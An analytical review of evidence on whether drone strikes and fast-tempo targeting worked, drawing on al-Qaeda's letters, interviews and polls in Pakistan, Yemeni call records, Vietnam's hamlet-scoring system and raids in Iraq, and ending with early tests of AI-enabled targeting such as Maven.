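When American forces killed bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, they took his files. The CIA released some 470,000 files in 2017, including software manuals and children's lessons. Loidolt (2022), in *Were Drone Strikes Effective?*, used the files to check officials' and scholars' claims about the drone campaign. He searched more than 25,000 documents for leaders' names and for words such as "drones" and "martyrdom", adding search terms as he went, and found just over 400 relevant documents. More than 250 of these were letters to, from or between senior leaders.

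Loidolt looked for evidence on the quality of al-Qaeda's personnel, how efficiently its leaders ran and controlled it, and how much it relied on its haven in Pakistan's tribal areas. To assess personnel, he checked whether leaders named a successor after each death and whether they doubted the successor. Fewer meetings, slower decisions and disobedient subordinates would point to a loss of efficiency or control. If leaders sent newcomers elsewhere or moved out themselves, the haven was failing. He treated a letter as the best evidence when its author blamed drones for the problem. When an author described a problem without blaming drones, Loidolt looked for other explanations.

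Drones hurt al-Qaeda, but most of the damage came late. Until 2008 its leaders replaced most of their dead without much difficulty. In March 2008 Attiya Abd al-Rahman, one of the most senior leaders, told bin Laden that recent losses had "almost" shaken the pillars. The branch that planned attacks in the West had more trouble replacing its dead. Its new head described himself as "not competent", and bin Laden eventually agreed. When bin Laden asked for a replacement in 2009, Attiya answered that two suitable men had died and that the one who remained was "flawed".

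Shortages spread to other branches in 2010. Attiya reported ten deaths in a single letter without naming any replacements. Several smugglers who were supposed to move bin Laden's son out of Waziristan died one after another. In November Attiya complained of "a severe deficiency in cadres", but the same month he listed 14 possible future leaders. After al-Qaeda's operations chief in Pakistan died, a cousin took over and, by at least one account, did the job better.

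The leaders were also slow to change their habits. In 2008 they were still receiving Taliban delegations and a journalist from Al Jazeera, and in 2009 they ran a leadership course. Bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, did not order a halt to meetings until April 2010. After that, decisions and letters took longer. The North African branch asked in March 2010 how to answer a truce offer from Mauritania, and bin Laden was still undecided in October. Early in 2011 Attiya warned him that the next letter might take two or three months.

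In January 2011 bin Laden ordered a complete evacuation of the tribal areas. He had read reports of the strikes and excerpts from *Obama's Wars*, in which the American journalist Bob Woodward described the surveillance there. Families left first. Some of the men refused to go, saying they would rather die than face arrest.

American officials had announced some of these results before they happened. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, said in 2009 that al-Qaeda was "seeking shelter elsewhere". But that June Attiya was telling bin Laden that his men in the region were ready to receive bin Laden's family. Attiya proposed a substantial withdrawal a year later. In February 2009 Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that less skilled juniors were replacing dead leaders. That was true of the branch that planned attacks in the West, but not yet of most other branches.

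The evidence that leaders lost control of their subordinates is mixed. In 2010 some Pakistani members wanted to defect and a once-trusted operative stopped obeying. But the leaders had faced similar disobedience in 2008, when they were still meeting freely, and by 2010 they were also short of money. They could still organise an attack on Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, in which a German operative led 15 militants, and direct a plot against oil tankers.

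Loidolt concludes that the strikes eventually outpaced al-Qaeda's ability to replace people and train new ones. This is the best direct evidence for the argument that a force can kill commanders faster than a group can produce them. Most of the effects appeared in 2010, when the CIA carried out about ten strikes a month, seven years before the Pentagon founded Project Maven. The letters don't show how much of the damage came from this faster pace and how much from losses that had built up since 2004. Faster strikes might have done the same damage sooner, but might also have persuaded bin Laden to evacuate sooner.

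Loidolt assumes that if al-Qaeda's leaders never mentioned a problem, drones had not caused it. This is reasonable for staff shortages, which they complained about constantly, but less so for recruitment, because men in hiding might not hear about a teenager who joined another group in a village they never visited. The leaders never reported an increase in local support in their letters, which is good evidence that they saw no benefit from public anger but weaker evidence that no militant group benefited. The files also stop in May 2011 and contain little about the lower ranks.

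### Interviews about life under drones

In *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018), the political scientist Asfandyar Mir uses interviews and other material from 2004 to 2014 to study al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. Mir finds that both groups expanded until 2007, but that from 2008, as American surveillance improved, they lost bases and many of their members deserted.

*The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir's own summary of this research, attributes much of the damage to the fear of strikes that he and Moore also describe in their statistical study. Leaders and fighters came to suspect one another of spying for the Americans. Surviving mid-level members told Mir there had been no stream of angry recruits. Even when people volunteered, commanders struggled to take them in because any of them might be a spy. A strike could therefore make someone willing to join without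 the group gaining a fighter. In the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Leadership Targeting and Drones* (2020), Mir still describes the local communities as deeply aggrieved.

Residents gave similar accounts to Neha Ansari, who studies military technology, in interviews for *Precise and Popular* (Ansari, 2022). They described Pakistani Taliban leaders who could not all gather in one place, and whose factions fought over the succession when one of them died. A man from North Waziristan told her that the Taliban felt safe only when it was cloudy.

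That remark creates a problem for studies that use cloud as an instrumental variable, because militants who meet and travel under cloud may also carry out more attacks. If they attack at once, cloudy weeks will be more violent for this reason, and strikes will look less harmful than they are. If they attack a week or two later, under a clear sky, strikes could look more harmful than they are.

Interviews with survivors are also biased. They exclude men who joined to avenge a brother and then died, and those still fighting are unlikely to talk to a researcher from an American university. A deserter may also find it easier to blame drones than to admit that he lost faith or wanted better pay.

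Mir and Loidolt also date the damage differently. Mir sees setbacks from 2008, whereas al-Qaeda's leaders were writing cheerfully about Waziristan well into 2009. Ordinary fighters may have become afraid before their leaders did, or the Pakistani Taliban before al-Qaeda. Some of the people Mir interviewed may also have remembered the worst years most clearly. But if attacks fell before 2010, caution among al-Qaeda's leaders can't be the main reason for the decline.

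To explain the campaign's success, Mir argues that a force needs detailed knowledge of the civilian population, which he calls legibility, and the ability to act on a lead before it goes stale. Legibility comes from intercepted calls, population records and long observation of people's routines. AI-enabled targeting is meant to improve both legibility and speed, so his account gives some reason to expect it to help. But he also credits covert help from Pakistani intelligence, nearby bases and broad authority to strike, none of which software can provide. He says that until 2013 the United States lacked sustained surveillance and a capable local partner in Yemen, and operated there under strict rules.

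### Who supported the strikes

Pakistanis overwhelmingly opposed drone strikes in national polls, but majorities supported them in interviews with people from the tribal areas. The figures below for Pew, an American polling organisation, and for the four tribal-area surveys come from Butt (2019), in *Article Review 108*. New America ran one of those surveys, a Pakistani organisation called CAMP ran two, and Farooq Yousaf, a researcher, published the other.

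| Study | People asked | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2014 | Pakistanis nationwide | 3% | 66% |
| New America, 2010 | Residents of the tribal areas | 22% | 76% |
| CAMP, 2010 | Residents of the tribal areas | 29% | 59% |
| CAMP, 2011 | Residents of the tribal areas | 6% | 63% |
| Yousaf, 2017 | Residents of the tribal areas | 27% | 69% |
| Shah, interviews in 2015 | 147 adults from North Waziristan | Most | A minority |
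| Ansari, published 2022 | 116 people from the tribal areas | About two-thirds | At most a third |

The Pew poll is the easiest to explain. Shah (2016), in *Drone Blowback in Pakistan is a Myth. Here’s Why*, points out that Pew's sample was mostly urban and that its interviewers had no access to the conflict zone. Butt notes that Pew weights its results to correct for the urban bias, but weighting cannot add the views of people in areas the interviewers couldn't reach. The poll is good evidence of what Pakistanis thought of a campaign that most of them knew from the news, although 30 percent of respondents gave no answer.

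Aqil Shah, a political scientist, sought to interview people whom Pew's surveys had missed. According to The Quint's *Myth Busted US Drones Aren’t Making Pakistanis Vengeful*, 64 percent of his interviewees believed that strikes accurately targeted militants, and 56 percent thought that drones seldom killed anyone else.

Shah's sample was not random. It included lawyers, reporters, businessmen, party officials and maliks, the tribal leaders who had traditionally run local affairs. The Taliban executed hundreds of maliks and their relatives, which gave many of these people good reason to welcome strikes on the Taliban. Shah criticised the New America survey partly because so many residents had fled the area beforehand. Butt finds this criticism odd because Shah's own sample consisted of displaced people.

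Fear could bias the answers in either direction. In 2010 militants were hunting for spies in North Waziristan, so praising drones to a stranger was risky. People who had left by 2015 had less to fear from the Taliban but may have wanted to show the Pakistani authorities that they had no sympathy for militants.

Opinions of drones also depend on the alternative people have in mind. Many residents preferred drones to the Pakistani army's ground operations, but someone who prefers one missile to a month of shelling may reasonably want neither.

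Interviewees may also misremember their earlier views. People who supported strikes told Ansari that they had opposed them at first and had changed their minds between 2009 and 2011. CAMP's surveys from the time show support falling from 29 percent in 2010 to 6 percent in 2011. A drop that large in a year is suspicious, and CAMP may have changed its question. Anger could also explain the drop, because a drone fired on a tribal council in Datta Khel in 2011 and killed more than 40 people. Either way, the surveys don't support what people later remembered.

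The evidence suggests that support was higher in North Waziristan, and among people the Taliban had threatened, than in the tribal areas as a whole. It does not show that most residents of the tribal areas approved.

### A few recruits are enough

*Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (Shah, 2018) finds little or no evidence that civilian deaths lead people to join terrorist groups and retaliate against the United States. In a reply to his critics in the magazine Warscapes, Shah says that this is the common version of the blowback argument and the one he was testing. The paper attributes recruitment to political and economic grievances, repression by the Pakistani state and militants who forced young men to join.

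But even an accurate survey showing that most people supported the strikes could not rule out this kind of blowback. Suppose half of the three million people in the tribal areas were adults, and strikes led one adult in a thousand to join a militant group. Those 1,500 recruits would replace more than half of the militants killed by drones under President Obama, according to New America's figures. A random sample of 147 adults would have an 86 percent chance of including none of these recruits, and any recruit in the sample would probably not admit to having joined.

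Public disapproval of strikes does not show that strikes drive recruitment, because two-thirds of Pakistanis can disapprove without any of them joining a militant group. Shah's interviews are more useful as evidence about recruitment than as a measure of public opinion, because people in a small community often know who joined and why.

Butt objects that Shah defines blowback too narrowly, counting it only if strikes create more terrorists than they eliminate. If hostility also counts, Pew's polls are evidence of blowback, though they do not show how much of the hostility drones caused. The share of Pakistanis with an unfavourable view of the United States rose from 68 percent in 2010 to 80 percent in 2012, and Butt links this partly to the surge in strikes. But the raid on bin Laden's house and NATO's accidental killing of Pakistani soldiers also happened in 2011. The largest fall in favourable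 views, from 27 to 15 percent, came between 2006 and 2007, before strikes became frequent. Butt attributes it to the publicity that followed a single 2006 strike that killed about 80 civilians.

Shah also raises the case of Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square in New York. Shahzad told the court that attacks would continue until the United States ended its drone strikes, among other things. Shah thinks Shahzad would probably have become a terrorist anyway because he had so many other grievances. That may be right, but it is hard to see what would count as evidence if a terrorist's own explanation doesn't. However, a defendant's statement is also propaganda, and one case can't show how common this motive is.

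Some consequences of the strikes fit neither definition. Militants tortured people into confessing that they had guided the drones, and killed many of those they suspected. These victims do not appear in counts of people killed by missiles. If better targeting depends on more informers, or militants think it does, it could increase this violence even as fewer missiles hit the wrong house.

### Phone records from Yemen

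Phone records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to answer a question. Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records*, analysed more than 12 billion calls and texts by about 6 million customers of one Yemeni phone company, from January 2010 to October 2012. The records show which tower handled each call, and therefore roughly where the caller was, but they don't contain the conversations.

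American drones carried out 108 strikes in Yemen in that period. The researchers studied 74 of them, leaving out 34 that had no phone coverage nearby. They counted customers as exposed if those customers made a call within 15 miles of a strike around the time it happened. They then compared how far the exposed customers travelled each day with how far they had travelled two days before the strike.

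On the day of a strike, exposed customers travelled 24 percent farther than usual, or about 6.5 extra kilometres. About 4,500 of them, or 5.3 percent, left the area for at least a day. About half of these returned within five days, but roughly a quarter stayed away for more than a month. Nearly all who left were probably civilians, since 97 percent went to government-held territory, while militants usually fled to their own strongholds.

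People fled even though about 90 percent of the strikes killed no civilians, according to press-based records. A strike that killed ten civilians led about 41 more customers to stay away for at least a month than a strike that killed none.

The researchers suspect that people feared another strike. Drones give little warning and are hard to predict, so a family can't tell whether staying is safe. It made little difference whether the strike killed a senior militant. It also made little difference whether the strike came early or late in the campaign, so people do not seem to have got used to them.

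Bertolotti and colleagues also looked at five other violent events in Yemen, including a bombing at the presidential palace and a gun attack on the police academy. On average, only 1.7 percent of nearby customers left after these events, and none stayed away for more than 30 days. But after three of the five, travel that day rose by a larger percentage than after the average drone strike. The drone strikes stand out because people stayed away afterward. Five events are too few to establish a general difference, and a bombing in a capital city may give people less reason to leave than fighting in a rural district.

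Something other than the strikes could also have caused people to flee. Strikes were most frequent in 2012, when Yemeni forces were fighting to retake territory from al-Qaeda's local branch, and that war displaced far more people than the drones did. The researchers found no unusual movement in the week before strikes and no overlap between the strikes and al-Qaeda attacks or known American ground operations. The strikes therefore likely caused people to flee directly, although a Yemeni army operation launched on the same day as a strike could still explain some of the movement.

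News of a strike travelled farther than the people who fled. *The effect of drone strikes on civilian communication*, by Christia, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, found that call volumes jumped after strikes in Yemen. In newer data reported in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*, about 85,000 customers were near at least one strike, and nearly as many others received a call from one of them within 80 minutes.

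This may help to explain the opinion polls in Pakistan. Research there by the political scientist Daniel Silverman, which Bertolotti and colleagues cite, found that drone strikes can get a bad reputation well beyond the battlefield. People far from a strike react to what they hear about it, and militants' propaganda can misinform them. A fall in civilian deaths might therefore change opinion in distant cities very slowly, if at all.

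The phone study doesn't measure later violence or recruitment. It also can't show whether people who fled came to hate the United States, blamed al-Qaeda for attracting the drones, or just wanted to sleep somewhere quieter. The researchers acknowledge in their summary that the data cannot show whether the campaign achieved its strategic aims. They also cite a survey from the late 2010s in which 84 percent of Yemenis called attacks on the United States a "logical consequence" of American actions in the region. That figure is weak evidence about drones because Yemen had by then been through years of a much larger war.

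Even so, the study found a harm that better identification would not remove. On average, about 61 of the company's customers left after each strike, and the company covered only about half of Yemen's adults. A system that always found the right person would prevent deaths from mistaken identity, but the neighbours might still leave. More neighbours would probably leave if the system also led to more strikes.

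### Agreement and conflict with the statistical studies

The letters and interviews support the main finding of Mir and Moore's *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, that drones reduced violence in the area beneath them partly through fear. They also show how this happened, at least from 2010, when al-Qaeda's leaders stopped meeting and waited months for replies.

The letters also show why a local fall in attacks may overstate the benefit. In October 2010 Attiya was moving operatives across the border to Afghanistan, and the following spring bin Laden told him to send some to the suburbs of Pakistani cities. A study of the tribal areas would count their departure as a success wherever they went next. This fits the evidence that strikes pushed militant activity towards the cities, though the letters do not show that the men who moved carried out more attacks.

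The letters support both sides of the debate over leadership decapitation, but for different periods. Al-Qaeda's succession procedures protected it until about 2008, as Jordan's theory of organizational resilience predicts. Then the losses mounted and the procedures stopped working well, which is closer to Price's view that terrorist leaders are hard to replace. Averaging over all these deaths in a dataset could hide the change.

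The letters provide only limited support for Rigterink's explanation that groups attack more after losing a leader because the new one has less control. Her result depends on counting attacks by al-Qaeda's foreign branches, and the letters show that those branches asked for guidance and sometimes followed it. In 2010 the North African branch changed its ransom demands to match a statement by bin Laden. But communication with the branches was already poor before drones forced the leaders into hiding. In 2007 al-Zawahiri blamed delays on Pakistani army operations and a difficult route. The leader of the Yemeni branch said his group had acted on its own in 2009 because it could not reach the leadership. Most of the hits in Rigterink's study probably came after the letters end, so the letters can't settle whether new leaders had less control.

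The studies disagree most sharply about retaliation. Saeed and Spagat find that strikes caused additional suicide bombings, while Mir, Shah and Loidolt find no sign that strikes brought in recruits. Both could be right if, as Saeed and Spagat propose, militants had prepared the bombings in advance. The group would then have fewer bombers left unless it could replace them. Testing this would require records of when individual bombers joined. Al-Qaeda's letters don't provide these, because they mostly concern its leaders and reveal little about the Pakistani Taliban's recruits.

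## Two earlier cases of systematic targeting: Vietnam and Iraq

Researchers who study the drone war in Pakistan know little about how the CIA chose its targets. They have better records of the methods used in two other campaigns, though neither involved machine learning. In Vietnam, American planners used a computer-generated score to help decide which places to bomb, so researchers can study targeting guided by an algorithm. In Iraq, US special operations forces went from 18 raids a month to 300 within two years, which lets researchers study the effects of a faster tempo.

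### How the hamlet score worked

In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began grading the security of hamlets, the small settlements that make up a Vietnamese village, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). At first American advisers relied on their own judgement. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades often didn't match actual conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed that system from computer tapes.

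Advisers and South Vietnamese officials visited hamlets, interviewed residents and answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy. Nineteen submodels used the answers to most of these questions. In each submodel, the computer first assigned equal probability to all five grades, then used Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities with new evidence, to calculate how likely each grade was given the answers.

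In a hypothetical submodel with two questions, the adviser answers "yes" to both: whether the hamlet went a month without seeing armed insurgents, and whether its chief sleeps there at night.

| Grade | Points | Chance of "yes" to question 1 | Chance of "yes" to question 2 | Probability of the grade after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| B | 4 | 80% | 40% | 32% |
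| C | 3 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| D | 2 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| E | 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The last column multiplies the two chances in each row. The computer would normally rescale the results to add up to 100 percent, but these already do. Weighting the points by these probabilities gives an average of 4.35, which the computer rounds to 4, a B.

The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time until it had a single grade. It combined two scores by averaging them and rounding down. If a hamlet scored 4.7 and 4.49 on two submodels, these were rounded to 5 and 4, and the combined score was 4. If the second score had been 4.5, the combined score would have been 5. Planners saw only the final grade for each hamlet.

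The system was less exact than it looked. The probabilities for at least one submodel came from a questionnaire to officers in the field. Their answers varied widely, and staff threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest.

The grade was also only one of several factors planners considered, along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops, but it could matter a lot when they knew little else. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence, and commanders planned most of them in advance under a quota.

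### Nearly identical hamlets with different grades

Planners tend to bomb places where an insurgency is strong or growing, so bombed hamlets would contain more insurgents than others even if the bombs had no effect. Dell and Querubin used the rounding of hamlet scores to avoid this problem. A hamlet that just missed an A was almost the same as one that just got it, but planners saw a B. Dell and Querubin recalculated the unrounded scores and compared hamlets just below each cutoff between grades with hamlets just above it.

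The table shows roughly how often fire struck near these hamlets in a given month.

| Line between grades | Just above the line | Just below the line | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| B and C | 25% | 30% | 46% |
| C and D | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| D and E | 55% | 75% | 3% |

Across all four lines, hamlets just below a line came under fire in a larger share of months in the next quarter than hamlets just above it. The difference was 5.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 28 percent. The data combine air strikes with artillery, but Dell and Querubin think aircraft account for most of the difference because ground operations didn't change at the lines.

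They used whether a hamlet fell below the line as an instrumental variable for bombing. It predicts bombing well enough to serve as an instrument, with a first-stage F-statistic of 14.9 for the next quarter and 11.5 for the whole period until the American withdrawal. Hamlets on either side of the lines had experienced similar amounts of bombing and insurgent activity before they received their grades.

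The system's pilot in 1969 provides a placebo test. The computer produced scores that year, but staff did not pass them on to planners. If hamlets just below the lines were bombed more than those just above for some reason other than their grade, the same gap should have appeared during the pilot. It didn't, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a gap as large as the later one.

### More bombing, more insurgents

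Dell and Querubin report the effect of going from no bombing to the average amount, which was fire near the inhabited part of a village in about a quarter of months. The Viet Cong were the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points | Range |
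|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 | 5 to 49 |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 | 6 to 45 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 | −1 to 18 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Residents have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |

Bombing therefore strengthened the insurgency and weakened the government it was meant to help. The result for attacks is the weakest, since its range includes zero.

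The large effects also depend on an extrapolation, so their direction is more certain than their size. Over the rest of the war, the share of months in which hamlets came under fire was 4.4 percentage points higher just below a line than just above it, and hamlets just below were about 4.5 points more likely to have a guerrilla squad. To reach 27 points, Dell and Querubin scale the difference up about sixfold, assuming that each additional month of bombing does as much harm as the last.

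Several checks support the finding that bombing worsened security. Security worsened mainly at the three lines where bombing changed, and not at the line between C and D. The advisers who answered the 169 questions may have had reasons to distort their answers, but surveys by Vietnamese interviewers also found that people just below the lines saw more Viet Cong terrorism. The extra fighters probably did not all come from elsewhere, because village squads consisted of locals and nearby villages showed little sign of a matching decline.

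A second comparison, between the US Marines and the Army, gives a similar result. The Marines, who commanded the northernmost region, used less firepower and placed small units in villages, while the Army relied on heavy firepower in the neighboring region. Near the boundary, Viet Cong attacks on hamlets were much less common on the Marines' side, though the Viet Cong's political branch was about equally active on both sides. The comparison covers only 302 hamlets, and the two services differed in other ways, including how long officers stayed in combat posts.

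### How strikes changed the score

The computer calculated a new score from new answers every three months, so a rounding accident should have mattered for only one quarter. Yet the gap in bombing over the rest of the war was almost as large as in the first quarter. Dell and Querubin attribute this to a feedback loop in which bombing made a hamlet less secure, its next score fell, and the lower score made further bombing more likely.

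The score in this loop could be perfectly accurate. The hamlet had become more dangerous, but its grade did not show that bombing was part of the reason. A planner who saw the grade drop from B to C would reasonably have thought that the insurgents were gaining ground and that the hamlet needed more attention. More accurate data would not have solved this problem, and might have made it worse by showing the decline sooner.

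AI-enabled targeting could create a similar loop if strikes change the behaviour that a model treats as suspicious. After a strike, for example, frightened residents may change phones, move house or contact relatives who belong to an armed group. If the model scores people partly on such behaviour, the strike will raise the scores of some people who have done nothing else suspicious. We can't tell from the Vietnam study whether any current system does this.

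Dell and Querubin's estimates reflect hamlets that planners bombed only because of a low score, since planners with good intelligence on an important target would have bombed it whatever its score. These were places where planners knew little. Dell and Querubin expect such cases to be most common when an air war speeds up and intelligence does not keep pace. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning an aircraft. As the air war grew, the military simplified this process so that it could assign more aircraft. A force that uses AI to nominate targets faster than analysts can check them would similarly be accepting less scrutiny in order to strike more targets.

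But the comparison has limits. The bombing in Vietnam was far less precise and discriminate than a guided missile aimed at a named person. Half of the bombs from the F-105, a common American bomber, fell more than 447 feet (136 metres) from the target, and many aircraft dropped napalm or cluster bombs. The hamlet score rated places, not people, and its probabilities came from officers' opinions rather than from patterns software found in data.

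Most importantly, the study measures the effect of bombing, not of using an algorithm. Fire hit inhabited areas more often in 1969, when planners did not have the new scores, than in 1970–72, when they did. But American forces were leaving Vietnam over those years, so we can infer almost nothing about the scores' effect from the decline. Without the scores, planners might have bombed different hamlets with equally bad results.

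### From 18 raids a month to 300

The American force that hunted al-Qaeda in Iraq, which Shultz (2018) calls Task Force 714, had trained for hostage rescues and other rare, carefully planned missions. His *The Irreducible Minimum* uses interviews with its commanders to describe how it changed. General Stanley McChrystal, who took charge in 2003, found that its raids went well but were too few to matter.

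The main delay came after each raid. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2011), units in Fallujah and Tikrit sometimes waited days for crucial intelligence because their antennas could not send classified material promptly. By the time anyone had studied a captured phone, the people in its contact list had often fled.

McChrystal's staff reorganised the work into a cycle of find, fix, finish, exploit and analyze. Analysts worked out who mattered and where he was, and a team captured or killed him. Specialists examined the phones, maps and documents from the raid and questioned any prisoners, and analysts used the results to choose the next target. In an account reposted on the blog Isegoria, McChrystal says his force had to become a network itself to move information quickly. He brought in people from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies, and let subordinates make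 decisions without waiting for senior officers.

The task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300, about ten a night, in August 2006. One success could lead to many more operations. Fox News' *Zarqawi Intel Leads to 452 Raids Across Iraq* reports that the 452 raids after the death of the group's leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006 led to 759 captures. Iraqi forces carried out 143 of those raids on their own.

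Software could speed up this cycle considerably, because the slowest steps were sorting and matching captured information. But the cycle also relied on soldiers entering buildings to seize phones and take prisoners. A missile destroys much of that evidence, so an air strike would probably yield less intelligence than a raid, even with equally fast software.

### The commanders' case

The commanders argue that the raids removed people faster than al-Qaeda in Iraq could replace them. The raids concentrated on the middle managers who ran the group's bomb workshops, finances and local cells. McChrystal told Shultz that looking for one key person at a time "was a fool's mission trying to be so precise". He wanted to hit many such people quickly, so that their replacements would be younger and less experienced.

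By late 2006, raiding team leaders were telling him that the group was "cracking", even though violence across Iraq was still rising. Prisoners described the damage, and intercepted messages later supported their accounts. William McRaven, McChrystal's deputy and later his successor, said the task force could measure how far a bomb-making unit's output fell after raids and how long it took to recover.

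This is much better evidence than a count of raids, because it concerns organizational resilience directly. But Shultz's article doesn't give the measurements, and his sources are the people who ran the campaign. McChrystal also concedes that nobody knew how many middle managers the group had, so the task force could count the ones it removed but couldn't tell what share of the total they were.

Shultz's figures on violence don't track tempo closely.

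| Period | Raids a month | Violent incidents a week |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | 18 | About 600 |
| August–September 2006 | 300 | More than 1,400 |
| Summer 2007 | About 300 | Nearly 1,800 at the peak |
| Late 2009 | About 60–90 | Fewer than 200 |

Violence more than doubled while the number of raids rose almost seventeenfold. It then kept rising for most of a year as raids continued at the higher rate, before it collapsed. Raids became less frequent in 2009 because al-Qaeda in Iraq was less active, so at that point the level of violence was driving the number of raids rather than the reverse.

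The commanders can reply that attrition takes time, as it does in the models of removal and replacement, and that violence might have risen further without the raids. The incident total also includes attacks by Shiite militias and other insurgents, so al-Qaeda in Iraq could have been weakening while the total rose. These points are reasonable, but they also mean that the later fall in the total doesn't prove the raids worked.

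### The surge and the Awakening

Two other large changes happened while the task force was operating at full speed. In the Awakening, which began in Anbar province in the autumn of 2006, Sunni tribes and many former insurgents turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq. The United States paid each of them about $300 a month to guard their own areas, and by the end of 2007 there were 100,000 of these "Sons of Iraq". In the surge, which began in February 2007, the United States sent about 30,000 more troops and moved many soldiers from large bases into smaller posts among the population.

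In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro examined whether the surge, the Awakening or both explain the fall in violence. They used military records of 193,264 violent incidents and interviews with 70 officers. For each of 38 areas, they compared the trend in violence over the three months before the Sons of Iraq began work with the trend over the three months after.

Before the Sons of Iraq appeared, violence fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month, measured against each area's worst month. Afterwards it fell by 5.8 points a month. Biddle and colleagues estimate that at the earlier rate, it could have taken more than three years of fighting at surge strength to reduce violence to the level Iraq reached within months.

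In 24 of the 38 areas, violence declined faster after the Sons of Iraq appeared. This is modest evidence, since a count of 24 or more would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if faster and slower declines were equally likely. The evidence is stronger where violence was still above half its peak, because the trend improved in 14 of those 15 areas. But places in an unusually violent period tend to calm down somewhat anyway, which could explain part of that improvement.

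Earlier revolts are further evidence that the Awakening also needed American protection. Sunni groups had tried to break with al-Qaeda in Iraq at least four times between 2004 and early 2006. The last attempt, the Anbar People's Council, had wide support, but al-Qaeda killed almost half of its founding elders within weeks and the council disbanded. Biddle and colleagues conclude that the tribes needed American troops nearby to survive reprisals, and that the surge depended on the Awakening to turn insurgents into allies.

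It is less settled whether violence peaked before or after the surge began. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, find that it had generally peaked before. If they are right, the extra troops deserve less credit for the decline, and the raids and the early Awakening may deserve more. Minkov and Tikuisis think several factors contributed and find it difficult to say which mattered most.

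### How much credit the raids deserve

Biddle and colleagues mention the argument that killing and capturing leaders broke the insurgency, but they do not test it. Their results do show that frequent raids alone were not enough to reduce violence everywhere. In half of the 38 areas, violence was still rising when the Sons of Iraq began work. By the time they began in most of these areas, the task force had been carrying out about 300 raids a month nationwide for many months.

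It may nevertheless have been necessary. The four failed revolts all happened before the task force reached its highest tempo, and the successful one began just as it did. Raids that removed al-Qaeda's local commanders could have made it harder for the group to assassinate tribal leaders. Lamb and Munsing (2011) similarly argue in *Secret Weapon* that teams combining soldiers with staff from several agencies put the insurgents on the defensive, which gave the effort to protect the population a chance to work.

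The Awakening could also have made the raids more accurate. Former insurgents knew who belonged to al-Qaeda in Iraq, where its safe houses were and where it had planted bombs. The number of raids stayed about the same after 2006, but a larger share may have reached the right house. In that case, some of the improvement that the commanders attribute to speed came from better identification, based on information from people who had changed sides. Software can search such information faster, but the military would still need insurgents who were willing to provide it.

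If informants in an area led to more raids there, the faster decline after the Sons of Iraq appeared also includes the effect of those raids. A monthly count of raids in each area would help to separate the effect of the raids from that of the Sons of Iraq. Without one, any percentage of the decline credited to faster raids would be a guess. The evidence is consistent with faster raids contributing substantially, but not with the claim that they were enough on their own.

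### The return as Islamic State

Even the commanders did not think they had destroyed the group. General Raymond Odierno, who led the coalition forces in Iraq, described what remained as an "irreducible minimum", meaning it could still carry out occasional attacks. In 2010, American and Iraqi forces killed or captured 26 insurgent leaders, including the top two. The survivors chose Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi as leader and rebuilt. By 2014 the group was calling itself the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant. That year it routed about 60,000 soldiers and police in six days and captured much of Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city.

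Shultz argues that the raids created an opportunity that the American and Iraqi governments wasted. The United States withdrew its last troops, including the task force, at the end of 2011. Iraq's prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, replaced Sunni officers with loyalists and broke a promise to the Sons of Iraq. Of more than 90,000 members, fewer than 10,000 received the government jobs they had expected.

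The group began to recover before the withdrawal, which weakens the otherwise plausible view that the raids worked for as long as they continued and that the group returned because they stopped. By October 2010, Iraqi officials were saying that hundreds of former Sons of Iraq appeared to have joined the insurgents. The task force was still in the country and removing leaders at the time. More raids might have slowed the group's return, but they would not have dealt with the grievances that were leading trained recruits to join it.

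## Tests of AI accuracy, speed and the people who use it

The raids in Iraq depended on how quickly analysts could sort captured phones and how often they then identified the right house. Armed forces can use a practice range to test whether software improves speed or accuracy, long before anyone knows how it affects an armed group. Most published results are about speed, and very few are about the hard part of counterterrorism, which is recognising a group's members.

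### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted figure is that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System can match a targeting staff of more than 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study compares a cell of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps with the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

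The corps got its 20-person result in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began in 2020. CSIS dates the result to the 2023 and 2024 exercises. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early exercise in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. John Cogbill, one of the corps's generals, said in a conference speech that the original aim was to find potential targets and pass them digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk, 2024). Later exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets.

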